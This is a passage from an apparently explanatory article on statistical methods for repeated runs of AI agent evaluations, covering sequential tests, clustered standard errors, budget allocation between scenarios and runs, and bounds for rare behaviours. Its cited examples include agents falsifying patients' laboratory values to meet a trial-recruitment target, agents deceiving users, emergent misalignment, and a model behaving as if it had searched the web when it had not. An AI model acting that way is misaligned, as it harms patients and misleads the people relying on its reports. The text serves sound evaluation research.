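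Other studies also find that small comparisons are unreliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared two agents using the same model by their averages over three runs, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. But keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. In the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, the score on all 500 coding tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten repetitions, depending on the configuration.

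*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, gives a more reassuring result. Across three complete repetitions, two models' scores had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, and the ranking stayed the same. This suggests that an average over many scenarios can be fairly stable even with one run per scenario, but three repetitions are too few to establish it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the larger standard deviation is 0.6 to 7.6 points.

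How consistent an agent looks also depends on what the researcher compares. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-type tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, while the details the agents gave the tools, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The details were less consistent on vague tasks (0.52) than on clear ones (0.72). Variation in the details had no clear relationship with success, but agents that varied their sequence of tools failed more often.

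The details can matter more in a medical setting. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two small models as clinical agents that order tests and medication, with five runs of each of 50 tasks at two temperatures. The larger model at the higher temperature placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, it placed orders in some runs but not others. Yet the benchmark recorded the same failure in every run for 22 of the 43 tasks, so a researcher who looked only at the verdicts would have called the agent consistent on those 22.

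Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that the chance of getting a mixed result, where some runs show the behaviour and others don't, depends on the number of runs. For a behaviour with a rate of 10%, that chance is 27% with three runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is 18% on average regardless of the number of runs, so researchers can use it to compare studies with different numbers of runs.

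A model can behave consistently and still be wrong. In Mehta's study, on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the model took nearly the same steps every time and was usually wrong. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. It barely helped the fourth model.

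### A pilot followed by targeted runs

A pilot is a small first round that shows where further runs would be most useful. For a study of how often an agent misbehaves in each of 100 scenarios, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Run every scenario five times and read the transcripts, so that broken tools and grading mistakes come to light while they are cheap to fix.
2. Sort the scenarios into settled ones, where all five runs agree, and mixed ones, where they don't.
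3. Give most of the remaining budget to the mixed scenarios, for example 40 new runs each, and a few new runs to each settled one.
4. Calculate the final rates from the new runs only.

The fourth step is needed because the pilot results are no longer a fair sample once they have been used to choose which scenarios get more runs. Suppose the true rate is 10% in all 100 scenarios. After five runs each, about 59 scenarios will show no events and look settled, and 41 will look mixed. A scenario only counts as mixed if at least one event occurred, so the observed rate among the mixed ones averages 24%. Adding 40 new runs to the original five reduces this average to 11.6%, which is still too high.

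The estimate of the overall rate can also be too low. If the researcher counts the 59 settled scenarios as 0% and uses only new runs for the mixed ones, the overall estimate is about 4%, less than half the true rate. The settled scenarios therefore need some new runs too. If every scenario's rate is estimated from new runs, each estimate is unbiased, and so is the plain average of all 100, even if some scenarios get more runs than others.

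To keep the pilot data, a researcher can take a weighted average of the pilot rate and the new rate, using weights that were chosen before the pilot and are the same in every scenario. Both rates are right on average, so the weighted average is too. This doesn't work if the pilot led to a change in the prompt, the tools or the grader, because the pilot runs then come from a different setup.

The same logic applies to choosing agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka began with three runs per combination of agent and model, and took the three agents with the highest averages on one provider's models into the main study. They say this first round could not rank the agents reliably, so a better agent may have been left out. But the main study used new runs, so luck in the first round did not affect the selected agents' final scores. They also acknowledge that they chose the widest gaps between agents,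 after seeing the results, to illustrate how many runs a comparison needs, and that gaps chosen this way tend to be exaggerated.

### Why stopping when the result looks good misleads

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of runs and its developer would like to report a rate of 10% or less. If the study is fixed at 30 runs, the chance of observing such a rate is 12%. If the developer instead checks after 10, 20 and 30 runs, and stops as soon as the observed rate is 10% or less, the chance rises to 42%. Every run is genuine, and the published report may look exactly like that of a study planned for 10 runs.

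A critic can mislead in the same way by running an agent until it misbehaves once, then reporting the rate as one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rate will average 26%.

Significance tests have the same weakness. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. When there is no effect, a single test at a planned sample size gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and each additional test as data come in adds another chance of one. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) simulates an experimenter who tests after each batch of data and adds another if the result is not significant, and finds false alarms about 15% of the time. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that a false alarm becomes practically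 certain if the experimenter can keep adding data and testing without limit.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. According to *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), their coverage holds when the number of queries is fixed in advance and may fail if the results determine when to stop. The paper's remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each observation, that are wide enough to give a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. A researcher can then look at the results as often as desired and stop at any point, but the interval is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of runs.

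### Testing 5% against 20%

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* is designed to let researchers check the results after every run and stop early. They first choose a tolerable rate and an intolerable one, say 5% and 20%, and set the risk of mistaking either for the other, say 5% in each case.

After each run, the researcher calculates the probability of the results so far at each of the two rates, and divides the probability at 20% by the probability at 5%. The ratio starts at 1. Each event multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each run without an event multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. The researcher accepts 20% if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts 5% if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise does another run.

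If no events occur, the ratio falls below 1/19 at the 18th run and the test accepts 5%. The probability of 18 runs without an event is 40% if the true rate is 5%, and 1.8% if it is 20%. Two events are never enough for the test to accept 20%, but three within the first ten runs are, because they give a ratio of at least 4³ × 0.84⁷ ≈ 19.

| Events so far | Accept 5% after this many runs | Accept 20% if the latest event came by run |
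|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | never |
| 1 | 27 | never |
| 2 | 36 | never |
| 3 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 54 | 19 |
| 5 | 63 | 28 |

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 28 runs on average if the true rate is 5% and about 19 if it is 20%. The actual averages are slightly higher because the ratio usually overshoots the limit. A study with a fixed number of runs needs 50 to achieve the same error rates, and the researcher would accept 20% if six or more runs showed the behaviour. Bhardwaj, who proposes Wald's test for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, reports that it reduced the number of runs by 78% in experiments with three kinds of agent task.

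The test only chooses between the two named rates. After 18 event-free runs it accepts 5%, but the ordinary 95% upper bound from those runs is 15%, so a developer can't cite the result as proof that the rate is 5% or lower. If the true rate is about 11%, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, so the test can take much longer, and whichever rate it accepts will be wrong.

The researcher also has to fix both rates before seeing the data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports simulations of a fair coin, checked after every toss for up to 500 tosses. The test rejected fairness if the probability ratio ever reached 20. This happened in 4.2% of simulations when the alternative was fixed in advance, but in 22.5% when it was repeatedly refitted to the data.

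### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Another approach is to stop once the interval is narrow, whatever the rate is. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. It keeps sampling the test items whose results are still uncertain and drops the others. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The items must come in random order, since otherwise the tool might stop after a series of easy ones.

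Stopping when an estimate is precise enough is much safer than stopping when the result is pleasing, but precision still depends partly on the result. Intervals are narrowest near 0 and 100%, so a scenario that happens to start with several runs without the event looks precise too early. Pilditch's tool compensates by treating the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. This rule never applied in the nine trials, because the lowest rate among them was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

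The tool uses Bayesian intervals, which some researchers regard as immune to optional stopping. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) confirms this for one definition of immunity but finds that immunity can fail with the default priors people use in practice. It seems prudent to simulate the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, at a few plausible rates and check how often the final interval contains the true rate.

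### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Teams that test an agent before each release usually want a pass-or-fail verdict, but a small study often can't provide one. Bhardwaj's scheme allows for this with three possible verdicts based on the Wilson interval. For an unwanted behaviour with a maximum acceptable rate, the agent passes if the whole interval is below the maximum and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the maximum, the test is inconclusive.

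Suppose the maximum acceptable rate is 15% and an agent misbehaves in 10% of the observed runs. With 5 events in 50 runs, the interval is 4% to 21%, so the test is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 10 events in 100 runs, where the interval is 6% to 17%. The agent passes only with 20 events in 200 runs, where the whole interval, 6.6% to 14.9%, is below 15%. A conventional test with two verdicts would have passed the agent after 50 runs, even though those results are compatible with a rate of 21%.

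A team that responds to an inconclusive result by adding runs until the verdict changes is stopping when the result looks good. The Wilson interval's stated coverage applies only to one look at a planned number of runs. A team that wants to look repeatedly should use a confidence sequence or Wald's sequential test, set a maximum number of runs in advance, and report "inconclusive" if it reaches that maximum without a decision.

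Under Bhardwaj's rule, a group of scenarios fails if any scenario fails and passes only if every scenario passes, so the chance of a false failure grows with the number of scenarios. If 50 scenarios all had rates exactly at the maximum, and each had a 2.5% chance of failing by chance alone, at least one would fail in 72% of studies. Bhardwaj therefore requires stronger evidence from each scenario as the number of scenarios grows, which means more runs per scenario for the same power to detect a real problem.

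## Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeated runs

Most published rates are averages over a set of scenarios. A team with a budget of 200 runs could run 200 scenarios once each, or ten scenarios 20 times each. One plan can produce an estimate several times more precise than the other. The difference depends on what the team wants the rate to describe and how much the behaviour varies between scenarios.

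### These scenarios, or scenarios like them

A team may want the average rate on exactly the scenarios it tested. For example, a company might run every new version of its agent on the same 30 workflows because its customers use them. The only uncertainty then comes from the randomness of the runs, and the company can make this uncertainty as small as it likes by running each workflow more times.

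More often, the claim also covers scenarios that the team didn't write, as in "The agent deceives its users in 12% of tasks with broken tools." Even if the team knew the exact rate in each of its own 40 scenarios, another 40 would have given a different average.

The measured rate of a behaviour can depend heavily on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an example from research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 selected questions and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Both rates can be accurate for their own questions, so drawing more samples from the same questions would not have removed the difference. Nadaf therefore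 reports every rate with the question set used to measure it.

An interval for the wider set also assumes that the tested scenarios are a random sample from it. This is rarely true, because researchers usually write scenarios by hand and keep the interesting ones. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The usual justification for reporting the interval anyway is that it shows how much the result would vary if the same people wrote another set in the same way.

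### Where the variance comes from

Suppose a study runs each of M scenarios R times, and scenario i has its own true rate, pᵢ. The observed share of that scenario's runs that show the behaviour has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R, as in the binomial formula for a single scenario.

Two quantities describe the wider set of scenarios. The *between-scenario variance*, B, is the variance of the true rates. The *within-scenario variance*, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over all scenarios, which is the average variance of a single run around its own scenario's rate. For a randomly chosen scenario, the observed share differs from the overall rate because the scenario is unusual and because its runs were lucky or unlucky. These two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to B + W/R. Averaging over M independent scenarios divides the sum by M:

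variance of the overall rate = (B + W/R) / M

More runs per scenario reduce only W/R. However many runs there are, the variance can't fall below B/M. More scenarios reduce both parts.

If the target is the fixed set of scenarios, B doesn't matter, because nobody is drawing new scenarios. The variance is then W/(MR), which depends only on the total number of runs.

For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, B and W add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall rate. (The average of p² is μ² + B, so W, the average of p − p², is μ − μ² − B.) With one run per scenario, the variance for the wider set is therefore μ(1 − μ)/M, the ordinary binomial formula. A study that runs each of 200 randomly chosen scenarios once can treat its results as 200 independent runs, but a study that runs the same scenario more than once can't treat those repeated runs as independent.

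In Miller's example with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, W is twice B. Running every question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running each four times reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

### Correlated runs and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance between single runs that comes from differences between scenarios:

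ρ = B / (B + W)

The correlation ρ is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, and a second run of one scenario is then as informative as a run of a new one. It is 1 if the agent always shows the behaviour in some scenarios and never in the others, in which case a second run adds nothing. With an overall rate of 12%, ρ would be 0.5 if 21% of scenarios provoked the behaviour in 56% of their runs and the other scenarios never did.

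Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives

variance = μ(1 − μ) / (MR) × (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance of an estimate from MR independent runs. The factor 1 + (R − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance becomes because runs are correlated. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would be equally precise. The effective sample size cannot exceed M/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten scenarios give an effective sample size of at most 20, even if the team runs each scenario a thousand times.

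The table shows three ways to use 200 runs when the overall rate is 12% and ρ is 0.5.

| Plan | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error, wider set | Standard error, these scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, run once | 1 | 200 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 40 scenarios, run 5 times | 3 | 67 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 scenarios, run 20 times | 10.5 | 19 | 7.4 points | 1.6 points |

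For the fixed set, the three plans are equally precise. For the wider set, the last plan's standard error is more than three times that of the first. Doubling the last plan's runs to 40 per scenario would leave its standard error at 7.4 points after rounding, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 7.3. Adding ten scenarios with 20 runs each would instead reduce it to 5.3.

Pooling all the runs, as if each came from a new scenario, hides this problem. Milletarì and Kundu show this in a simulation of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and 20 runs of each task. The average success rate was 0.48. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure for new tasks was 0.073, almost three times as large. For those 20 tasks alone, the correct standard error was 0.020, which reflects only the randomness within tasks, so the pooled figure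 was too large.

More runs per task make the pooled standard error more misleading. With 100 runs of each of 20 such tasks, the pooled formula would give about 0.011, but the true standard error for new tasks would still be about 0.065.

### What repetition bought in a coding test

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance by having 16 models attempt 99 recent problems in Python from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for 15,840 attempts in all. They used LeetCode's automatic tests to check whether each program was correct.

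With the detailed prompt, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. The median, which excludes two models whose settings differed from the rest, was 0.74. On average, a model either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeated runs had little randomness to average out.

Pooling all 495 attempts per model gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 59.6% of its attempts, with a pooled 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set of 99.

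Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling the results of three of the models, to check how often each kind of interval contained the true rate for new problems. Pooled 95% intervals contained it only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals built by resampling whole problems, and then the attempts within them, contained it about 95% of the time.

With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95% level, including all the pairs among the top three. The comparison accounted for all models facing the same problems, which makes differences between them easier to detect.

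Unlimited repetition would leave at least a fraction ρ of a single-run study's variance, so it would narrow the interval by at most 1 − √ρ, which is 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most variable answers. Most of this gain comes from the first few attempts. At five attempts per problem, the choice of problems already accounted for about 94% of the median model's variance, so any number of further attempts could narrow the interval by only about 3%.

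These figures treat the 99 problems as a random sample from a larger population. Zhou and colleagues concede that this is an idealisation, because they took the most recent public problems.

### The best number of runs for the money

If new scenarios cost nothing, one run of each is the most precise plan for the wider set. But someone has to write a scenario, build its tools and files, and check that it works. Suppose this costs c_s per scenario, and each run costs c_r. A budget then pays for budget/(c_s + R × c_r) scenarios. Putting that number into the variance formula gives

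variance = (B + W/R) × (c_s + R × c_r) / budget

As R rises, B × R × c_r grows and W × c_s/R shrinks. The variance is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the formula of Zhou and colleagues:

best R = √( (W/B) × (c_s/c_r) )

The best number of runs per scenario does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget should go toward more scenarios with the same number of runs each. W/B equals (1 − ρ)/ρ.

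Suppose a scenario costs $200 to write and check, a run costs $10, and ρ is 0.5. The best number of runs is √(1 × 20) ≈ 4.5. With $10,000 and an overall rate of 12%, the options look like this:

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Standard error, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 4.7 points |
| 3 | 43 | 129 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 33 | 330 | 4.2 points |
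| 20 | 25 | 500 | 4.7 points |

Anything from three to ten runs per scenario is about equally good, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. Zhou and colleagues also found that the exact number made little difference in their data. Given the medians of their variance estimates, five attempts per problem would be best if a new problem cost as much as 88 attempts. If a problem cost ten times more than that, using five attempts would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the best number for that cost. If it cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

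They conclude that on their problems the main reason for a second or third attempt is to learn how large B and W are. With one run per scenario, a researcher can calculate a valid interval for the wider set, but can't tell how much of the variation comes from the scenarios. That also rules out a proper interval for the fixed set. (The binomial formula would give one that is too wide.)

A pilot can provide estimates of B and W. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe doing this for a public collection of more than 70 tests. They run 100 randomly chosen items ten times each and estimate both variances. Following Miller, they then choose enough runs per item to make W/R much smaller than B. This works well for cheap question-and-answer tests. For agents at Bhardwaj's price of $5 to $15 per run, the pilot's 1,000 runs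 alone would cost $5,000 to $15,000. The rule also doesn't account for the price of scenarios, so it can be used to judge when repetition stops helping, but not whether the money would have been better spent on new scenarios.

A smaller pilot may be enough. When Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ from two or three attempts at half of their problems, their estimate differed from the value for the other half by about 0.1 on average. With all five attempts the difference was still 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems. A pilot that runs 50 scenarios twice each takes 100 runs, which can count towards the main study if the pilot is used only to choose a single number of runs for all scenarios.

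### Why misconduct may not behave like coding

There are good reasons not to assume a correlation of 0.74 in a study of deception or sabotage. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 where the provider allowed it, which is lower than many studies use and probably raised the correlation. Their models wrote one program per attempt, whereas an agent makes many choices in sequence and can go wrong at any of them. LeetCode's tests also give nearly the same result each time they check the same program, but a language model grader may score the same transcript differently if it grades it again, which adds to W and lowers ρ.

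A model either knows how to solve a typical programming problem or doesn't, which pushes success rates towards 0 or 100%. Misconduct rates may be less extreme, because researchers often design misconduct scenarios as dilemmas, and in a good dilemma an agent may plausibly choose either option.

For uncommon behaviours, the correlation depends on how concentrated the behaviour is in a few scenarios. If no scenario has a rate above q, then ρ can be at most (q − μ)/(1 − μ). For example, if the overall rate is 5% and no scenario exceeds 10%, the correlation is at most about 0.05. The design effect for five runs per scenario is then at most about 1.2, so repeated runs are nearly as good as new scenarios. But the overall rate is also 5% if one scenario in ten provokes the behaviour in half of its runs and the others never do. In that case the correlation is 0.47, and the design effect for five runs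 is 2.9. Although the two agents have the same overall rate, a pilot with a few runs per scenario can probably distinguish them.

### Analysing the results

The analysis for the wider set first reduces each scenario to its share of events. The estimate is the unweighted average of these shares, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √M. This standard error includes both kinds of variance, because the variance of the observed shares is B + W/R on average. It is the simplest form of a *clustered standard error*, which treats each group of related results as one observation.

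Suppose a team runs ten scenarios five times each. The behaviour appears in all five runs of one scenario, four runs of another, two of a third, one of a fourth, and none of the other six. The shares are 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and six zeros, so the average is 24%. Their standard deviation is 0.375, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 11.9 percentage points. Treating the 50 runs as independent would have given 6.0 points.

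The same data give an estimate of ρ. For each scenario, the team multiplies the share of events by the share of non-events, and then by R/(R − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. The average of the results estimates W:

W ≈ 1.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.07

The variance of the shares is 0.375² ≈ 0.140. Subtracting W/R = 0.014 leaves B ≈ 0.126, so ρ is about 0.126/0.196 = 0.64. For these ten scenarios alone, the standard error is √(0.07/50), or 3.7 percentage points.

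Scenarios can come in families, such as one template with different names filled in, or one task with several wordings of the prompt. Each family should then count as one group. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests with related questions. The clustered error was 1.1 times as large as the ordinary one on one reading test, three times as large on another, and 1.9 times as large on a test of the same mathematics problems translated into ten languages.

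A *cluster bootstrap* reaches a similar interval by computer:

1. Draw M scenarios at random from the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn scenario together, and calculate the overall rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

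The method also works for statistics without a simple formula, such as pass^k. Zhou and colleagues add a step that redraws the runs within each scenario. This counts part of the run-to-run noise twice, but in their simulations it widened the intervals by less than 5%, which roughly offset the ordinary version's slightly too narrow intervals.

The third option is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which describes how the rates vary across scenarios as well as how the runs vary. Bowyer and colleagues use a version with two unknowns, the overall rate μ and a concentration d. Each scenario's rate comes from a Beta distribution with parameters dμ and d(1 − μ), so the rates are all close to μ when d is large and mostly near 0 or 100% when d is small. In this model, ρ is exactly 1/(1 + d). The computer draws many pairs of μ and d from their prior distributions, weights each pair by the probability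 of the observed counts given that pair, and calculates the interval for μ from the weighted draws.

### An applied case with 40 scenarios

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether agents break rules to reach a performance target. In one of their 40 scenarios, an agent must recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 patients in its database are eligible. It can report the shortfall or falsify the laboratory values of the other 25. Each scenario has two prompts, one that requires the agent to meet the target and one that only presents the target as desirable. Li and colleagues ran 12 models once on each prompt at temperature zero, which gives 80 runs per model minus a few technical failures. A panel of language models graded the runs.

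The rate of rule-breaking varied widely between scenarios. In two of them, the agent checks experimental data against statistical thresholds and writes a report. The models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. A study that included only one of these two scenarios would have given a very different impression.

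Li and colleagues calculated their intervals with a cluster bootstrap that kept both runs of a scenario together. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rules in 43.8% of runs, with an interval of 30.0% to 57.5%. A Wilson interval, which treats the 80 runs as independent, would be narrower, at 33.4% to 54.7%.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of the correlation, ρ. Gemini's two runs had different outcomes in 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%. With two runs, W is half the share of scenarios where they disagree, so it is about 0.0875. The total variance is 0.438 × 0.562 = 0.246, which makes ρ about 0.64. The same calculation for the other ten models with any violations gives values from 0.2 to 0.8, and the median of all eleven is 0.6. That median is somewhat lower than the correlation in the coding study, but the comparison is loose because the two runs had different prompts, which tends to lower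 their agreement, and used temperature zero, which probably raises it.

If these values held for ordinary repeated runs, repetition would improve the benchmark's precision only slightly. Unlimited further runs of the 40 scenarios would narrow Gemini's margin of error from about ±14 points to ±12. Adding 40 new scenarios and running each twice would narrow it to ±10.

Cost is another reason to use a modest number of runs. The full study covered 21 models, including nine older ones, and cost $1,500 to $2,500 including grading, or roughly $1 to $1.50 per run. Suppose a scenario costs $300 to write and test, a run costs $1, and ρ is 0.6. For a study of a single model, the best number of runs per scenario would be √(0.67 × 300) ≈ 14. In a benchmark, all the models run the same scenarios, so they share the cost of writing and testing them. With 21 models, that cost falls to about $14 per scenario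 for each model, and the best number of runs falls to three.

Li and colleagues treat the 40 scenarios as a sample of possible stress tests of this kind, and say that the results do not estimate how often violations happen in real use.

### What fails with few scenarios

All of these methods estimate the variation between scenarios from those in the study, and a handful of scenarios may not show it. In the earlier example, 21% of scenarios provoke the behaviour in 56% of their runs and the rest never do. A study with ten randomly chosen scenarios has a 9% chance of including none of the provocative ones. Its estimated rate and clustered standard error would then both be zero, no matter how many times it ran each scenario. The cluster bootstrap would fail too, as the ordinary bootstrap does when a study records no events.

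In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, so the bootstrap interval was 0% to 0%. They therefore reported a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 8.8%, based on 40 scenarios without a violation. Counting the 80 runs as independent would have given a limit of 4.5%.

Even when some events occur, the standard deviation of ten shares is a rough estimate, and when it is too small, the interval is too narrow. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten scenarios and 2.78 for five. In the example with a rate of 24% and a standard error of 11.9 points, this widens the interval from 1%–47% to −3%–51%. The lower end can be negative because the method assumes a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution, which the average of six zeros and four larger shares doesn't have. A bootstrap interval avoids impossible values,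 but it tends to be too narrow, by about 5% with ten scenarios and 11% with five, before allowing for the uncertainty that the t distribution corrects for.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests with grouped questions. In small data sets, clustered standard errors with the normal approximation gave intervals that contained the true rate too rarely. Only the hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 99 problems, and the clustered normal intervals contained the true rate 93% to 95% of the time, which is nearly as often as they should. Researchers with about a hundred scenarios can therefore probably use whichever method is most convenient, but those with ten or twenty have good reason to prefer the Bayesian model.

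That recommendation may not hold for all data, because Bowyer and colleagues drew their simulated data from the distributions that the Bayesian model assumes, as they did for a single rate. Their prior for d implies a median ρ of 0.59 and only a 2.5% probability that ρ is below 0.21. This fits the coding results and most of the rough estimates for rule-breaking. For a behaviour that occurs at a similar low rate in every scenario, the prior assumes too much correlation, and with few scenarios there may be too little data to correct this. A researcher who expects such a behaviour should choose a prior that allows small values of ρ, and check how much the interval changes.

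No method makes up for having very few scenarios. Nadaf draws 50 answers to each of 8 standard questions in the main comparisons, and treats the prompt rather than the single answer as the unit of analysis. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, those 400 answers would give about as much information as 16 independent ones for a claim about questions in general. With so few scenarios, it is often more informative to give a separate rate and interval for each one, and to limit any overall figure to the scenarios tested.

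## Behaviours that are rare or never observed

Researchers can still put an upper limit on the rate of a behaviour they never observe. For severe behaviour, this limit is often the most important result, and it is usually higher than people expect.

### What zero events prove

The 95% upper bound after n independent runs without an event follows from the same reasoning as the bounds for unanimous runs. Setting the chance of such a result, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

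upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small rates, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

| Runs without an event | Upper bound | Rule of three |
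|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. A model that passes all 520 AdvBench prompts could still fail on one in 174 similar prompts.

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after zero events is about 3.7/n.

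A team that wants to show that a rate is below 1% needs 299 runs without an event. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing this test. To pass 90% of the time, an agent would need a true rate below about 0.035%. The team can instead plan a larger study that allows for an event or two, since one event in 473 runs or two in 628 also puts the upper bound at 1%. But it has to choose the number of runs and allowed events in advance, because adding runs in response to an event is a form of stopping when the result looks good.

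### Runs needed to see a rare behaviour

The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs 299 independent runs if the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%, 30,000 for 0.01% and 300,000 for 0.001%. At $5 to $15 per run, 300,000 runs would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million.

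A behaviour with a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, would occur about ten times per million uses, but there is a 90% chance that it would never occur in a study of 10,000 runs.

Measuring the rate of a rare behaviour takes far more runs than seeing it once. For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 100,000, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a standard error of one in a million, a tenth of the rate, requires 10 million runs. About 100 of those runs would show the behaviour.

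In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Some kinds of misbehaviour might not appear in the simulation at all, and zero would be a poor forecast for them, so the researchers added half an event and half a non-event to each count. With this adjustment, 0 events in 100 replies gives a forecast of about 0.5%.

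Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

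Someone also has to notice a new kind of misbehaviour among hundreds of thousands of replies. The OpenAI team assumed that its audit would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. To be 95% sure of catching every new kind, if there were up to ten, the team could rule out only rates above 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases of each kind. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%, but the rule assumes a single kind of behaviour and an audit that never misses a case. Even a million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

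### How much a clean result should change one's mind

When a behaviour never appears in a sample, an upper bound shows which rates are implausible. Kaur's analysis uses the likelihood ratio from Wald's sequential test to measure how far that result should shift belief between two specific rates.

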